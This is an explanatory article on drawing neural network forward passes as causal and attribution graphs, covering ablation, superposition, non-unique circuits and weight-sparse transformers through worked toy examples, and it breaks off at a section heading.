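# Drawing a neural network's forward pass as a causal graph, and what the drawing can and cannot show

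## What a forward pass is and how it is drawn as a graph

A neural network computes an output from an input through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple fixed functions. An image classifier takes the pixels of a photograph and outputs probabilities for what the photograph shows. A language model takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every piece of text that might come next. One run of the network from input to output is a *forward pass*. It produces thousands or millions of intermediate numbers, called *hidden values*.

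Anyone who has a copy of the network can print all of its activations. Google's blog post *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) gives "neuron 538 fired a little bit" as an example of what a researcher learns this way, and concedes that this is little help even to experts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) makes the more general point that researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a network, but that knowing these facts is not enough to understand why it behaves as it does.

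One response is to draw the numbers as a graph, where each node is a single number or a group of them and the edges show how they influence one another. Researchers have done this for a network with two hidden neurons and for a commercial language model. Such a drawing can be correct without helping a reader understand what the numbers mean, or it can help and still be incorrect.

### Neurons, layers and transformers

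The basic unit of a network is the *neuron*. It multiplies each of its inputs by a *weight*, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function $f$ to the sum:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The result $a$ is the neuron's *activation*. A common choice of $f$ is the ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 and no bias has an activation of 5 on the inputs 3 and 1. On the inputs 1 and 3 the sum is −1, so the activation is 0. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed across forward passes, while the activations depend on the input.

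Neurons are arranged in *layers*, each of which takes its inputs from earlier layers. Without the nonlinear function, extra layers would add nothing, because you could multiply all the weights together and replace the layers with one weighted sum. The nonlinear function makes the effect of one number on a later one depend on the other numbers. In the example, raising the first input from 0 to 1 changes nothing when the second input is 3. This dependence causes much of the difficulty in drawing networks.

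Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Every layer then adds something to the vector at each position, and this running sum is the *residual stream*. A layer usually has two parts, *attention* and an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. Each *attention head* computes how much weight to give to the other positions it can access, and brings in a mixture of their contents. The MLP is a block of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. A fixed function then turns the logits into probabilities.

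*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, describes the residual stream as a passive communication channel, since it only holds the sum of the original input vector and everything the layers have added. This complicates the drawing because whatever layer 3 adds is still part of the sum at layer 20, so an edge can run from any layer to any later one.

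### Why a forward pass is already a causal graph

Geiger and colleagues define a deterministic causal model as a set of variables with a mechanism for each, where a mechanism is a function that gives the variable's value from the values of the others. A network fits this definition as it stands. The variable $Y$ is a *parent* of $X$, and the graph has an edge from $Y$ to $X$, if there is at least one setting $\mathbf{z}$ of all the other variables under which two values of $Y$ lead to different values of $X$:

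$$F_X(\mathbf{z}, y) \neq F_X(\mathbf{z}, y')$$

The definition comes with an operation, the *hard intervention*, which replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. In a network, this means pausing the forward pass, overwriting an activation with a chosen number and recomputing everything downstream. Researchers can seldom intervene so cleanly on brains or economies. Geiger and colleagues hold claims about a network's structure to a strict experimental standard because researchers can measure and manipulate every small variable in it with perfect precision.

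Under this definition, one setting of the other variables is enough to create an edge, so in an ordinary network nearly every neuron in a layer is a parent of nearly every neuron in the next, and the drawing is a solid block of lines. Even sparse wiring does not always help. The abstract of World Wide's seminar talk *A Game Theoretical Framework for Quantifying Causes in Neural Networks* reports on a sparsely connected echo state network, a type of network with loops in its wiring. Every node could still influence other nodes, and the speaker concluded that a bare list of causal relationships gave no useful information. A readable graph therefore needs some measure of how much each influence matters.

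### Computational, causal and attribution graphs

Three different objects are called "the graph" of a network. The *computational graph* is the complete record of which operations feed which. Taylor and Kriegeskorte (2023), in *TorchLens*, present a software package that draws it for models written in PyTorch, a widely used programming library. The package saves the result of every operation in a forward pass, then feeds the saved values back through the operations and checks that they reproduce the original output. This check matters because it is easy to save an array with the right shape but the wrong numbers. The usual tool for extracting hidden values also misses some operations. For example, it can capture a ReLU written as a module but not the same ReLU written as a function call. A computational graph that passes the check is complete and correct, but its only labels are the names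 of the operations, and a single box may represent a whole layer of neurons.

In a *causal graph*, the edges show what would change if a node took another value. Mueller and colleagues treat the computational graph as the network's full causal graph but consider it too large to interpret directly, so researchers look for a smaller graph to represent it. The theory of causal abstraction gives a test for the smaller graph. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then the third. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then replaces the hidden value that is supposed to hold the partial sum in the first run with the corresponding value from the second. If the hypothesis is right, the first run should now output 9 + 3 = 12. The share of such swaps on which the network and the hypothesis agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.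 *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that at 100% the small graph is an exact abstraction of the network; for large language models, the realistic aim is an approximate one. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory does not specify which interventions to try, so the value of a high score depends on which swaps the researcher chose.

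An *attribution graph* covers a single input, and its edges score how much each node contributed to later nodes and to the output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) drew such graphs for an 18-layer language model after replacing its MLPs with transcoders, which they had trained to imitate the MLPs in more readable units. The software package *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* produces graphs of the same kind. The nodes in these graphs are the input tokens, the output logits, the active *features* (learned units that researchers take to stand for one concept each) and error nodes, which hold whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce.

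A neuron whose activation is 0 on a given input illustrates the difference between causal and attribution edges. It contributes nothing on that input, so it does not appear in the attribution graph. It keeps its edges in the causal graph, because setting its activation to 5 might well change the output. A reader who treats one prompt's attribution graph as the network's general mechanism will overlook such neurons.

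### Changing values and scoring influence

To find out how much a node matters, a researcher changes it. *Ablation* replaces its value with zero, with an average or with its value on another input. Mueller and colleagues write the result as an *indirect effect*:

$$IE = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

Here $m$ is a measure of the output on input $x$ (such as the logit of the correct answer), $z_1$ is the value of node $z$ in the normal run, and $z_2$ is its replacement. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes swapping activations between two prompts that differ in one key detail, where the swapped node can be anything from the whole residual stream at one position to a single neuron. *Steering* uses the same operation to change the output in an intended way. The researcher scales an activation, or sets it to a chosen value, and checks whether the output moves in the direction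 that the node's label predicts.

Mueller and colleagues report that when researchers ablate one attention head, others can compensate, so a small drop in performance does not prove that the head had a small role. This weakness applies to every graph built from ablation. Ablation is also slow, since testing every node separately takes one forward pass per node.

*Attribution* covers methods that assign each node a share of the credit for a result, and the versions that take little compute estimate all the effects at once. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018), the research article that the Google post announced, multiplies each activation by its gradient, the rate at which the output rises as the activation rises. This can give the wrong answer. When the neuron with weights 2 and −1 receives the inputs 3 and 1, the first input gets an attribution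 of 3 × 2 = 6, but setting that input to zero lowers the activation from 5 to 0, a change of 5, because the ReLU cuts off everything below zero. The size of an activation alone is an even worse guide. *How important is a neuron* (2019) observes that a ReLU never outputs a negative number, yet its influence on the prediction can be negative. Olah and colleagues thought that no attribution method was clearly right and that all the available ones might be somewhat off.

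Researchers use these scores to *prune* the graph, removing the nodes and edges that contribute least. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) computes the contribution of every node in the computational graph and then prunes. The remaining graph is a *circuit*, which *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) defines as a minimal subgraph that executes a specific task.

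*Faithfulness* is how closely a circuit, the part of the model that is kept, reproduces the behaviour of the whole model. Mueller and colleagues found researchers using the word in two incompatible senses. If a model gets 80% of a set of questions right and a circuit inside it gets 95%, the circuit is unfaithful in the sense of matching the full model, mistakes included, but does very well in the sense of capturing the components that produce good performance. The survey lists interpretability to humans as a separate measure that may need human evaluators, and a faithfulness score cannot replace it.

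### Drawing activations, weights or attributions

A graph can display several kinds of number, which help answer different questions. According to Olah and colleagues, activations show what the network detected in an input, gradients show what would change its behaviour, and attributions show what caused the behaviour it produced. Weights differ from all three because they do not depend on the input. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare weights to the instructions of a compiled computer program and regard them as what researchers ultimately want to understand. They remark that people who study artificial networks have ready access to weights, which neuroscientists who map the connections between cells would very much like to have.

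They also say that every activation, weight and gradient can be inspected, and that the hard part is working out what the values represent. A weight of 0.8 between neuron 12 and neuron 340 is hard to interpret until we know what both neurons represent. For image classifiers, they use *feature visualisation*, which generates a picture of what most excites a neuron. They compare this picture to a variable name for a register in a compiled program. Using these pictures, we can tell from the weights into one car neuron that it responds to windows above wheels.

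Drawings like this can lead to discoveries. *Summit* (2019) is a system that draws the important neurons in an image classifier and their influence on one another. It showed that the classifier's decision for "tench", a kind of fish, depended partly on a feature for hands holding a fish. The classifier was accurate on tench, so its accuracy alone would not have revealed this.

A drawing of weights can also mislead. Neurons often interact through a layer between them, and Voss and colleagues handle this by multiplying the weights of adjacent layers while ignoring the nonlinear step. This method fails for neurons that detect boundaries. These neurons respond equally to a change from coarse to fine texture and to the reverse, so the same earlier neuron can have both a strong positive and a strong negative influence on them. The two influences cancel out in the multiplied weights, and the drawing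 shows no connection. There are also many small weights that nobody has time to inspect, and Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much of the explanation lies there.

### The choice of nodes

Mueller and colleagues propose that interpretability should aim to extract causal graphs. They treat an "algorithm" inside a network as essentially a complete causal graph that explains how the model will generalise. On this view, the main decision is what to count as a node, which they call a *mediator*, and it comes before any measurement. They present this as an opinionated stance and acknowledge that much work in the field uses a looser notion of mechanism.

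Early researchers hardly faced this decision. In 1986 Rumelhart and his co-authors, who popularised the standard method of training networks, could inspect every activation and weight in their networks and compare the result with how a person would solve the task. In a modern model, each option has a drawback. There are few layers, but each one holds so much that knowing a fact is "in layer 12" explains little. Neurons are easy to list and test one by one, but the same neuron may respond to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, so no sensible label fits it. There are too many groups of neurons to search exhaustively, since even 30 neurons allow more than a billion combinations. Attention heads are far fewer than neurons, but almost all of them have several roles.

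The remaining option is a *direction*, a weighted mixture of many neurons' activations. Directions may suit the network better because it stores more concepts than it has neurons, which is called superposition. But there are infinitely many directions, and the mixing weights are not part of the network. Researchers have to learn them with tools such as sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active features. This makes the nodes easier to read, but more of the drawing comes from something the researcher has added. Even directions may be too simple, since language models appear to represent the days of the week as a circle.

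Explaining a causal graph in words is difficult whatever its nodes are. Mueller and colleagues concede that the same graph can fit many different explanations, depending on the data behind it, and that plain-language descriptions of neurons and features often miss cases they should cover and cover cases they should not. Interventions can establish that a node matters to the output, but the node's label is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

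Any drawing of a forward pass therefore raises the same questions. What are its nodes, and do they exist in the network itself or only in a substitute for it? Does an edge stand for a weight, the measured result of an intervention, or an estimated contribution on one input? Who or what labeled the nodes, and from which examples? Which parts of the drawing did the researchers test by changing the network, and did they test the labels as well as the edges? How much of the computation did they prune or never include before anyone looked at the result?

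## A two-neuron network drawn in full

Exclusive-or is a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, that returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A single weighted sum cannot compute it. If you plot the four possible inputs as the corners of a square, the two that should give 1 are diagonally opposite, and no straight line separates them from the other two. Ma (2025), in *Goodfellow Deep Learning*, summarises the textbook chapter that uses this problem to show what ReLU neurons add to a network. Two hidden neurons are enough:

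$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Here is the forward pass for the input (1, 1), with each edge labelled by what it adds to the sum at its far end:

```
x1 = 1 ──(+1)──┐
               ├── h1 = 2 ──(+2)──┐
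x2 = 1 ──(+1)──┘                  │
                                  ├── y = 0
x1 = 1 ──(+1)──┐                  │
x2 = 1 ──(+1)──┼── h2 = 1 ──(−2)──┘
bias   ──(−1)──┘
```

This drawing includes every neuron and connection, and you can check the output by hand, but it does not show what the hidden values mean or how much each one matters.

### What the numbers leave open

In this pass $h_2$ is 1, which fits the labels "both inputs are on", "the number of inputs that are on, minus one", "half of $h_1$" and "the same as $x_1$". Running the network on (1, 0) rules out the last two, because $h_2$ is then 0 while half of $h_1$ is 0.5 and $x_1$ is 1. The first two fit all four of the task's inputs, as long as the count minus one stops at zero. Separating them requires an input from outside the task. On (3, 0), only one input is on, yet $h_2$ is 2, which fits a sum minus one and contradicts "both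 inputs are on". But exclusive-or never involves a 3, so it is debatable whether this test shows what $h_2$ means when the network computes exclusive-or.

The size of an activation is partly arbitrary too. Suppose we multiply both weights into $h_1$ by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. Because ReLU(10z) = 10 · ReLU(z), $h_1$ is now 20 on (1, 1), its outgoing weight is 0.1, and it still adds 2 to the output. The two networks give the same output on every input, but a drawing that sized nodes by activation would make $h_1$ ten times larger in the rescaled one. The contribution (the activation times the outgoing weight) stays the same, which is a good reason to draw contributions. Rescaling also changes the effect of steering. Adding 1 to $h_1$ raises $y$ by 1 in the original network but by only 0.1 in the rescaled one.

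Contributions can also mislead, because large ones can cancel. On (1, 1) the edges into $y$ carry +2 and −2 and the output is 0, while on (1, 0) a single edge carries +1 and the output is 1, so the edges are thickest on an input where the output is zero. Deleting both hidden neurons also leaves $y$ at 0 on (1, 1), so a researcher who tested faithfulness only on this input could prune the entire hidden layer and report a perfect score.

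Ablation gives different results depending on the replacement value. On (1, 1), setting $h_2$ to zero gives $y = 2$, but setting it to its average over the four inputs, 0.25, gives $y = 1.5$. On (1, 0), where $h_2$ is already 0, zeroing it changes nothing, while using the average lowers $y$ from 1 to 0.5. Over all four inputs, the mean absolute change in $y$ is 0.5 with zero and 0.75 with the average. So zeroing makes $h_2$ look more important on (1, 1) but less important overall. Both measurements are correct, because zeroing measures the effect of silencing the neuron and averaging measures the effect of removing its variation between inputs.

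*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* identifies six ways in which ablation experiments often vary, and finds that the faithfulness scores of published circuits are highly sensitive to them. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gives an example from the language model Qwen3-0.6B, which answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's margin for the right answer (the gap between the logits of the two options) by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. Giving the selected neurons the values they had on other capital questions also barely changed the margin. Their activations hardly varied from question to question, with a median deviation of 0.12 against a median size of 2.53. The model depended on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and Yavuz found no evidence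 that they carried anything specific to the question, although the zeroing result alone suggests that they hold facts about capitals.

### Three concepts in two numbers

In the exclusive-or network we could at least consider each hidden value separately. That stops working when a network stores more concepts than it has hidden values. Suppose it has to keep track of three concepts with two numbers. It can give each concept a direction:

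$$A = (1,\ 0) \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The three directions are 120 degrees apart. When several concepts are present, the network adds their directions together. To read off a concept, a later neuron multiplies the two stored numbers by that concept's coordinates and adds the results. If only A is present, the stored numbers are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. A ReLU turns the negative readings into 0, so the result is correct. If A and B are both present, the stored numbers are (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A and B are 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the stored numbers are (0, 0), the same as when none is present.

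The first stored number is 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C, so no single label fits it. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is *polysemantic*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain such neurons by superposition. Their definition uses the matrix $W$, whose columns are the features' directions. A representation is in superposition if $W^TW$ is not invertible. In the example:

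$$W^TW = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each column lists the three readings when one concept is present. The off-diagonal entries are *interference*, the false readings for absent concepts. Each row sums to zero, so all three readings are zero when the three concepts occur together.

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the concepts occur together. If each is present on 10% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together on only 2.8% of inputs. If each is present on half of inputs, that figure rises to 50%. Elhage and colleagues observed the corresponding change in small networks that they trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then restore them. When the features were almost always present, the network stored the two most important ones in separate dimensions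 and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Larger networks have much more room. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues credit earlier papers with the idea of superposition but say they know of no earlier unambiguous demonstration of it in a neural network. They warn that it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks. They thought neurons with one clean meaning were rare in large language models, but the work on Llama 3.1 8B, described later, disputes this.

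Later studies of toy models examine when features overlap and when the network leaves them out. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives all features equal importance and identifies an intermediate phase, in which the stored features already overlap but the network still leaves some out. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses 1,000 features that differ in frequency. The network tended to represent the more frequent ones better, and most features had a direction of length close to either 1 (stored) or 0 (not stored). According to *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), interference is minimal when the compression is mild and substantial when many features share few neurons. So if a concept is missing from the graph, the network may have mixed it into other nodes or never stored it.

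Superposition also limits what ablating a single neuron can show. When only B is present, setting the first stored number to zero lowers the reading for B from 1 to about 0.75 and produces no false reading for A, so the damage is easy to miss. The same ablation erases A completely. To remove A and leave B intact when both are present, we have to subtract the direction (1, 0), which turns (0.5, 0.87) into (−0.5, 0.87). Ordinary hard interventions cannot isolate a quantity spread over overlapping sets of neurons, so Geiger and colleagues extended the theory of causal abstraction to include interventions that translate the activations into new variables, change one of those, and translate back.

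### When a single coordinate has no meaning

Even without superposition, a single hidden number may mean nothing. Suppose one layer passes the numbers 3 and 1 to the next, with no nonlinear function in between. We could change the first layer's weights so that it passes their sum and difference, 4 and 2, and change the next layer's weights so that it recovers 3 as (4 + 2)/2 and 1 as (4 − 2)/2. The network's output would be the same on every input. Elhage and colleagues describe the general case, in which applying any invertible linear transformation $M$, such as a rotation, to the stored vector and its inverse $M^{-1}$ before the following weights leaves the model's output unchanged. Any label given to the first coordinate before the change could now be wrong, and we couldn't detect the error from the network's output.

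A ReLU stops the mixing from cancelling out. Applied to 1 and −3, a ReLU gives 1 and 0. If we first convert the numbers to their sum and difference, −2 and 4, the ReLU gives 0 and 4, and converting back gives 2 and −2 instead of 1 and 0. The original coordinates are therefore special to this computation. Elhage and colleagues call them a *privileged basis* and usually reserve the word "neuron" for directions in such a basis.

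The MLP layers of a transformer have a privileged basis. The residual stream does not, so a single coordinate, such as number 200, need not mean anything by itself. A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a neuron means, but does not guarantee a clear answer. It encourages features to line up with neurons, while superposition works against that alignment.

### Several circuits for the same behaviour

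The exclusive-or network has so few parts that there is little choice about which of them to keep. Adding two neurons changes this. Let $h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_4 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, and let the output be

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 - 2h_2 + h_3 + h_4)$$

where any value above 0.25 counts as "yes". This network also computes exclusive-or. There are 16 ways to keep some of its four hidden neurons and set the others to zero, and six of them give the right answer on all four inputs. Two of the six cannot be made smaller: $h_1$ with $h_2$, and $h_3$ with $h_4$. They have no neuron in common and they work differently. One pair counts the inputs and corrects the count, while the other compares the inputs with each other. A researcher who found either pair could call it "the circuit" and point to perfect accuracy. Ablating the other pair would seem to confirm this, since the answers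 would not change (redundant causes of this kind return with GPT-2 small).

Méloux and colleagues asked in 2025 whether the field's standards guarantee a unique explanation. They trained networks small enough to list every candidate explanation, and tested the two main ways of finding one: finding a circuit and then interpreting it, or starting with an algorithm and then looking for a place in the network that implements it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) summarise the outcome by saying that several circuits, several interpretations and several alignments between algorithm and network met the criteria at the same time. Even a single circuit could have more than one valid interpretation, so the ambiguity affects the label as well as the choice of nodes.

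*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* followed up by studying more small networks trained on Boolean functions, which include exclusive-or. Larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly linked to uniqueness, so making a network sparse enough to draw does not guarantee a single correct drawing.

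One reply is that it was never reasonable to demand a unique explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a simpler causal model whose output stays within a set error of the circuit's output. Every circuit is therefore an interpretation of itself, and choosing different variables yields others. Some of this multiplicity is harmless, since "the sum minus one, cut off at zero" and "both inputs are on" can describe the same neuron at different levels of detail. But this reply does not help with the four-neuron network, where counting and comparing are rival accounts at the same level. Méloux and colleagues accept that prediction and control may not require a unique explanation, but they think the lack of one is a serious problem if an explanation is supposed to provide understanding.

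Stricter tests could also reduce the number of candidates. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post in a series that takes up their question, finds that counterfactual tests separate circuits better than observation or intervention alone, though the result depends on the causal framework the researcher assumes. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they can use arbitrarily complicated maps between the activations and the algorithm's variables. Most studies avoid this by allowing only linear maps, but that restriction comes from a belief about how networks encode information, not from the definition of causal abstraction.

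The most encouraging answer comes from larger models. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, and only the tokens' frequency in the training data varied. The circuits had different edges for common and rare tokens, as if the models treated them differently. Yet edges found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in all models above 70 million parameters a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They concluded that the circuits were different drawings of one computation. To check their method, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the tests detected two mechanisms.

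This result covers a simple copying task, with a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement. Its nodes are whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so differences inside a block would not show up. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that the choice of nodes matters. Circuits made of large components were consistent across inputs but consisted of largely the same MLP blocks for every task. Circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks but were not consistent across inputs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) is also more pessimistic than Bayat Makou and colleagues, and argues that circuit evidence does not survive defensible changes to the analysis.

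Yavuz examined the question at the level of neurons, in three language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they had on a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step, here Simba. This made the model prefer the intermediate step in 28 of the 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the preferred answer in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough.

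Such alternatives were more common when the model was unsure of its original answer. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with a small margin and in 4 of 13 with a large one, although Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results. Values from an unrelated question also lowered the margin considerably, so part of the effect came from disrupting the correct answer. Still, the study is a useful warning that when a graph highlights a dozen neurons, the group may be sufficient without being necessary, and half of it may work just as well.

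### A complete record of a microprocessor

Researchers can record every internal state of a simulated microprocessor, just as they can with a neural network. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and the Atari video game system. Engineers understand this chip at every level, so Jonas and Kording could compare what the methods found with how the chip works. Earlier work had reconstructed the wiring of all 3,510 transistors from microscope images, accurately enough to simulate the chip running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of state information per second.

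Jonas and Kording first removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, which would suggest a "Donkey Kong transistor" to someone who didn't know how the chip works. Jonas and Kording call this finding grossly misleading, because the transistors implement simple operations, such as addition, that aren't specific to any game. The experiment has the same form as ablating neurons one by one. It correctly identified which transistors each game needed to start, but naming a transistor after the one game it stopped would misdescribe what the transistor does.

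Recording activity did not work much better. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although none of the five that Jonas and Kording plotted was directly related to it. They also drew a graph of influence between parts of the chip using Granger causality, which tests whether the past activity of one part helps to predict another. Some edges were right, such as the one from the registers, which hold the numbers in use, to the accumulator, which holds the running result. But for *Pitfall* the graph lacked the real edge from the accumulator back to the registers. When they compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals, some matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, but these matches explained little about how the chip processes information.

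An engineering student would explain the chip as a machine that fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses an arithmetic unit to change the contents of its registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. This explanation leaves out most individual transistors and uses larger parts whose inputs and outputs people can describe. None of the methods recovered it, although the data were complete.

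A complete record can still be useful. Jonas and Kording needed the wiring diagram to simulate the chip at all. They used the methods in a deliberately naive way and observed only the start of three games, and they accept that removing transistors could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Researchers who study neural networks can arrange such conditions. The study is therefore stronger evidence against collecting data and hoping that structure will emerge than against testing a specific hypothesis.

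The methods can also find structure where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), co-authored by Méloux, reports that several interpretability methods, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "responses" using the standard analysis of the time. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives.

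Jonas and Kording thought that testing a structure would be reasonably easy once somebody had hypothesised the right one. The four-neuron network shows why the alternatives need testing too, because both the pair of neurons that counts and the pair that compares would pass a check of the network's answers.

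## Networks trained to be sparse enough to draw

The full graph of an ordinary network has too many edges to read, but a weight of zero needs no edge. If most of the weights were zero, the computational graph, or at least the whole circuit for one task, might fit on a page without approximation. According to the survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, Mozer and Smolensky reported in 1988 that pruning made networks with tens to hundreds of parameters easier to interpret. The survey leaves open whether this also holds for networks with millions or billions of parameters.

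### A digit classifier and a pole-balancing agent

In *Sparsity and interpretability?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Böhm and colleagues (2020) tried the idea on a small classifier of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. They pruned the network, reset the surviving weights to their initial values and retrained it. With 539 of its 26,432 weights left (2%), it classified 90.5% of the test images correctly, compared with over 95% before pruning. They then drew every remaining multiplication and addition as a graph with 963 nodes and 1,173 edges, but found it difficult to extract any insight from it.

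Two changes helped. Neurons in the first hidden layer take their inputs directly from the pixels, so Böhm and colleagues replaced each neuron's incoming edges with a small picture of its weights. Some of these pictures showed recognisable shapes, and others looked like random pixels. They also drew a separate graph for each digit, although this hid which parts the digits share. The later layers were still hard to follow.

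A picture of weights is readable whether or not most of the weights are zero, so Böhm and colleagues had little reason to prune the first layer. In another version, they left that layer intact and pruned the later ones much harder. Because the first layer holds 25,088 weights, the network kept 95% of its total. Its accuracy was 93.5%, and the graph for each digit now fitted into one clear diagram, even though so few weights had been removed. They concluded that the number of weights is probably not the best measure of how interpretable a network is.

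The new drawing showed that the output for the digit 2 was constant, so the network classifies an image as a 2 when the scores for all the other digits are low enough. A commenter on the post noticed that the network identifies most digits by ruling out the others. For example, ink near the bottom edge counts strongly against a 1. The commenter suggested that this works because the dataset places each digit's centre of mass in the middle of the image, so the lower end of a top-heavy 7 sits closer to the edge than that of a 1. This guess could be tested by centring the digits differently, which should make the network learn another strategy.

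Böhm and colleagues also pruned an agent that balances a pole on a moving cart. Its graph showed that the cart's velocity, one of the inputs, had no influence, but the agent still reached the maximum score. The method failed for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so a single weight produces many edges. Pruning one such network to 187 weights reduced its accuracy to 80%, and the graph for a single output still had 1,659 nodes.

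### Forcing weights to zero during training

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI brought sparsity to language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers on Python code with most of the weights held at zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero, though a weight could return if a later step made it large enough. They started with a dense network and gradually lowered the share of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activations, so that about 1 in 4 was nonzero at each node location.

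This constraint makes it hard for a model to spread a concept over many neurons, because each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, called *channels*. There is also more reason to think that each channel has its own meaning than in an ordinary transformer, because mixing the channels would make most of the zero weights nonzero, which the training rule doesn't allow.

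Gao and colleagues kept one part of the model dense, a table that adjusts the score of every possible next token according to the current token. They added it so that the sparse weights did not have to store common token pairs, and they considered it simple enough to understand without sparsity.

### Isolating a circuit and testing it

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. The nodes in their graphs are as small as possible. Each is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a single read from or write to a residual channel. Each nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge.

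For each task, an algorithm learns which nodes to keep by minimising prediction error and circuit size together. It fixes each removed node at its average activation over the training data. It produces the smallest circuit it can find that reaches a target error, normally a cross-entropy loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

One study compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python code about equally well, and found that the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given loss. Making a model sparser shrank its circuits but worsened its predictions. Widening it while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gave both smaller circuits and better predictions.

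Gao and colleagues argue that a circuit is *sufficient* because it still performs the task when every other node is fixed at its average. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the algorithm searches for a set of nodes that passes exactly this test. They argue that the circuit is also *necessary* because performance on the task collapsed when they ablated only the circuit and left the rest of the model intact. The rest of the model therefore contained no complete backup, unlike in the four-neuron exclusive-or network, where either pair of neurons could replace the other.

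### Closing a string with the matching quotation mark

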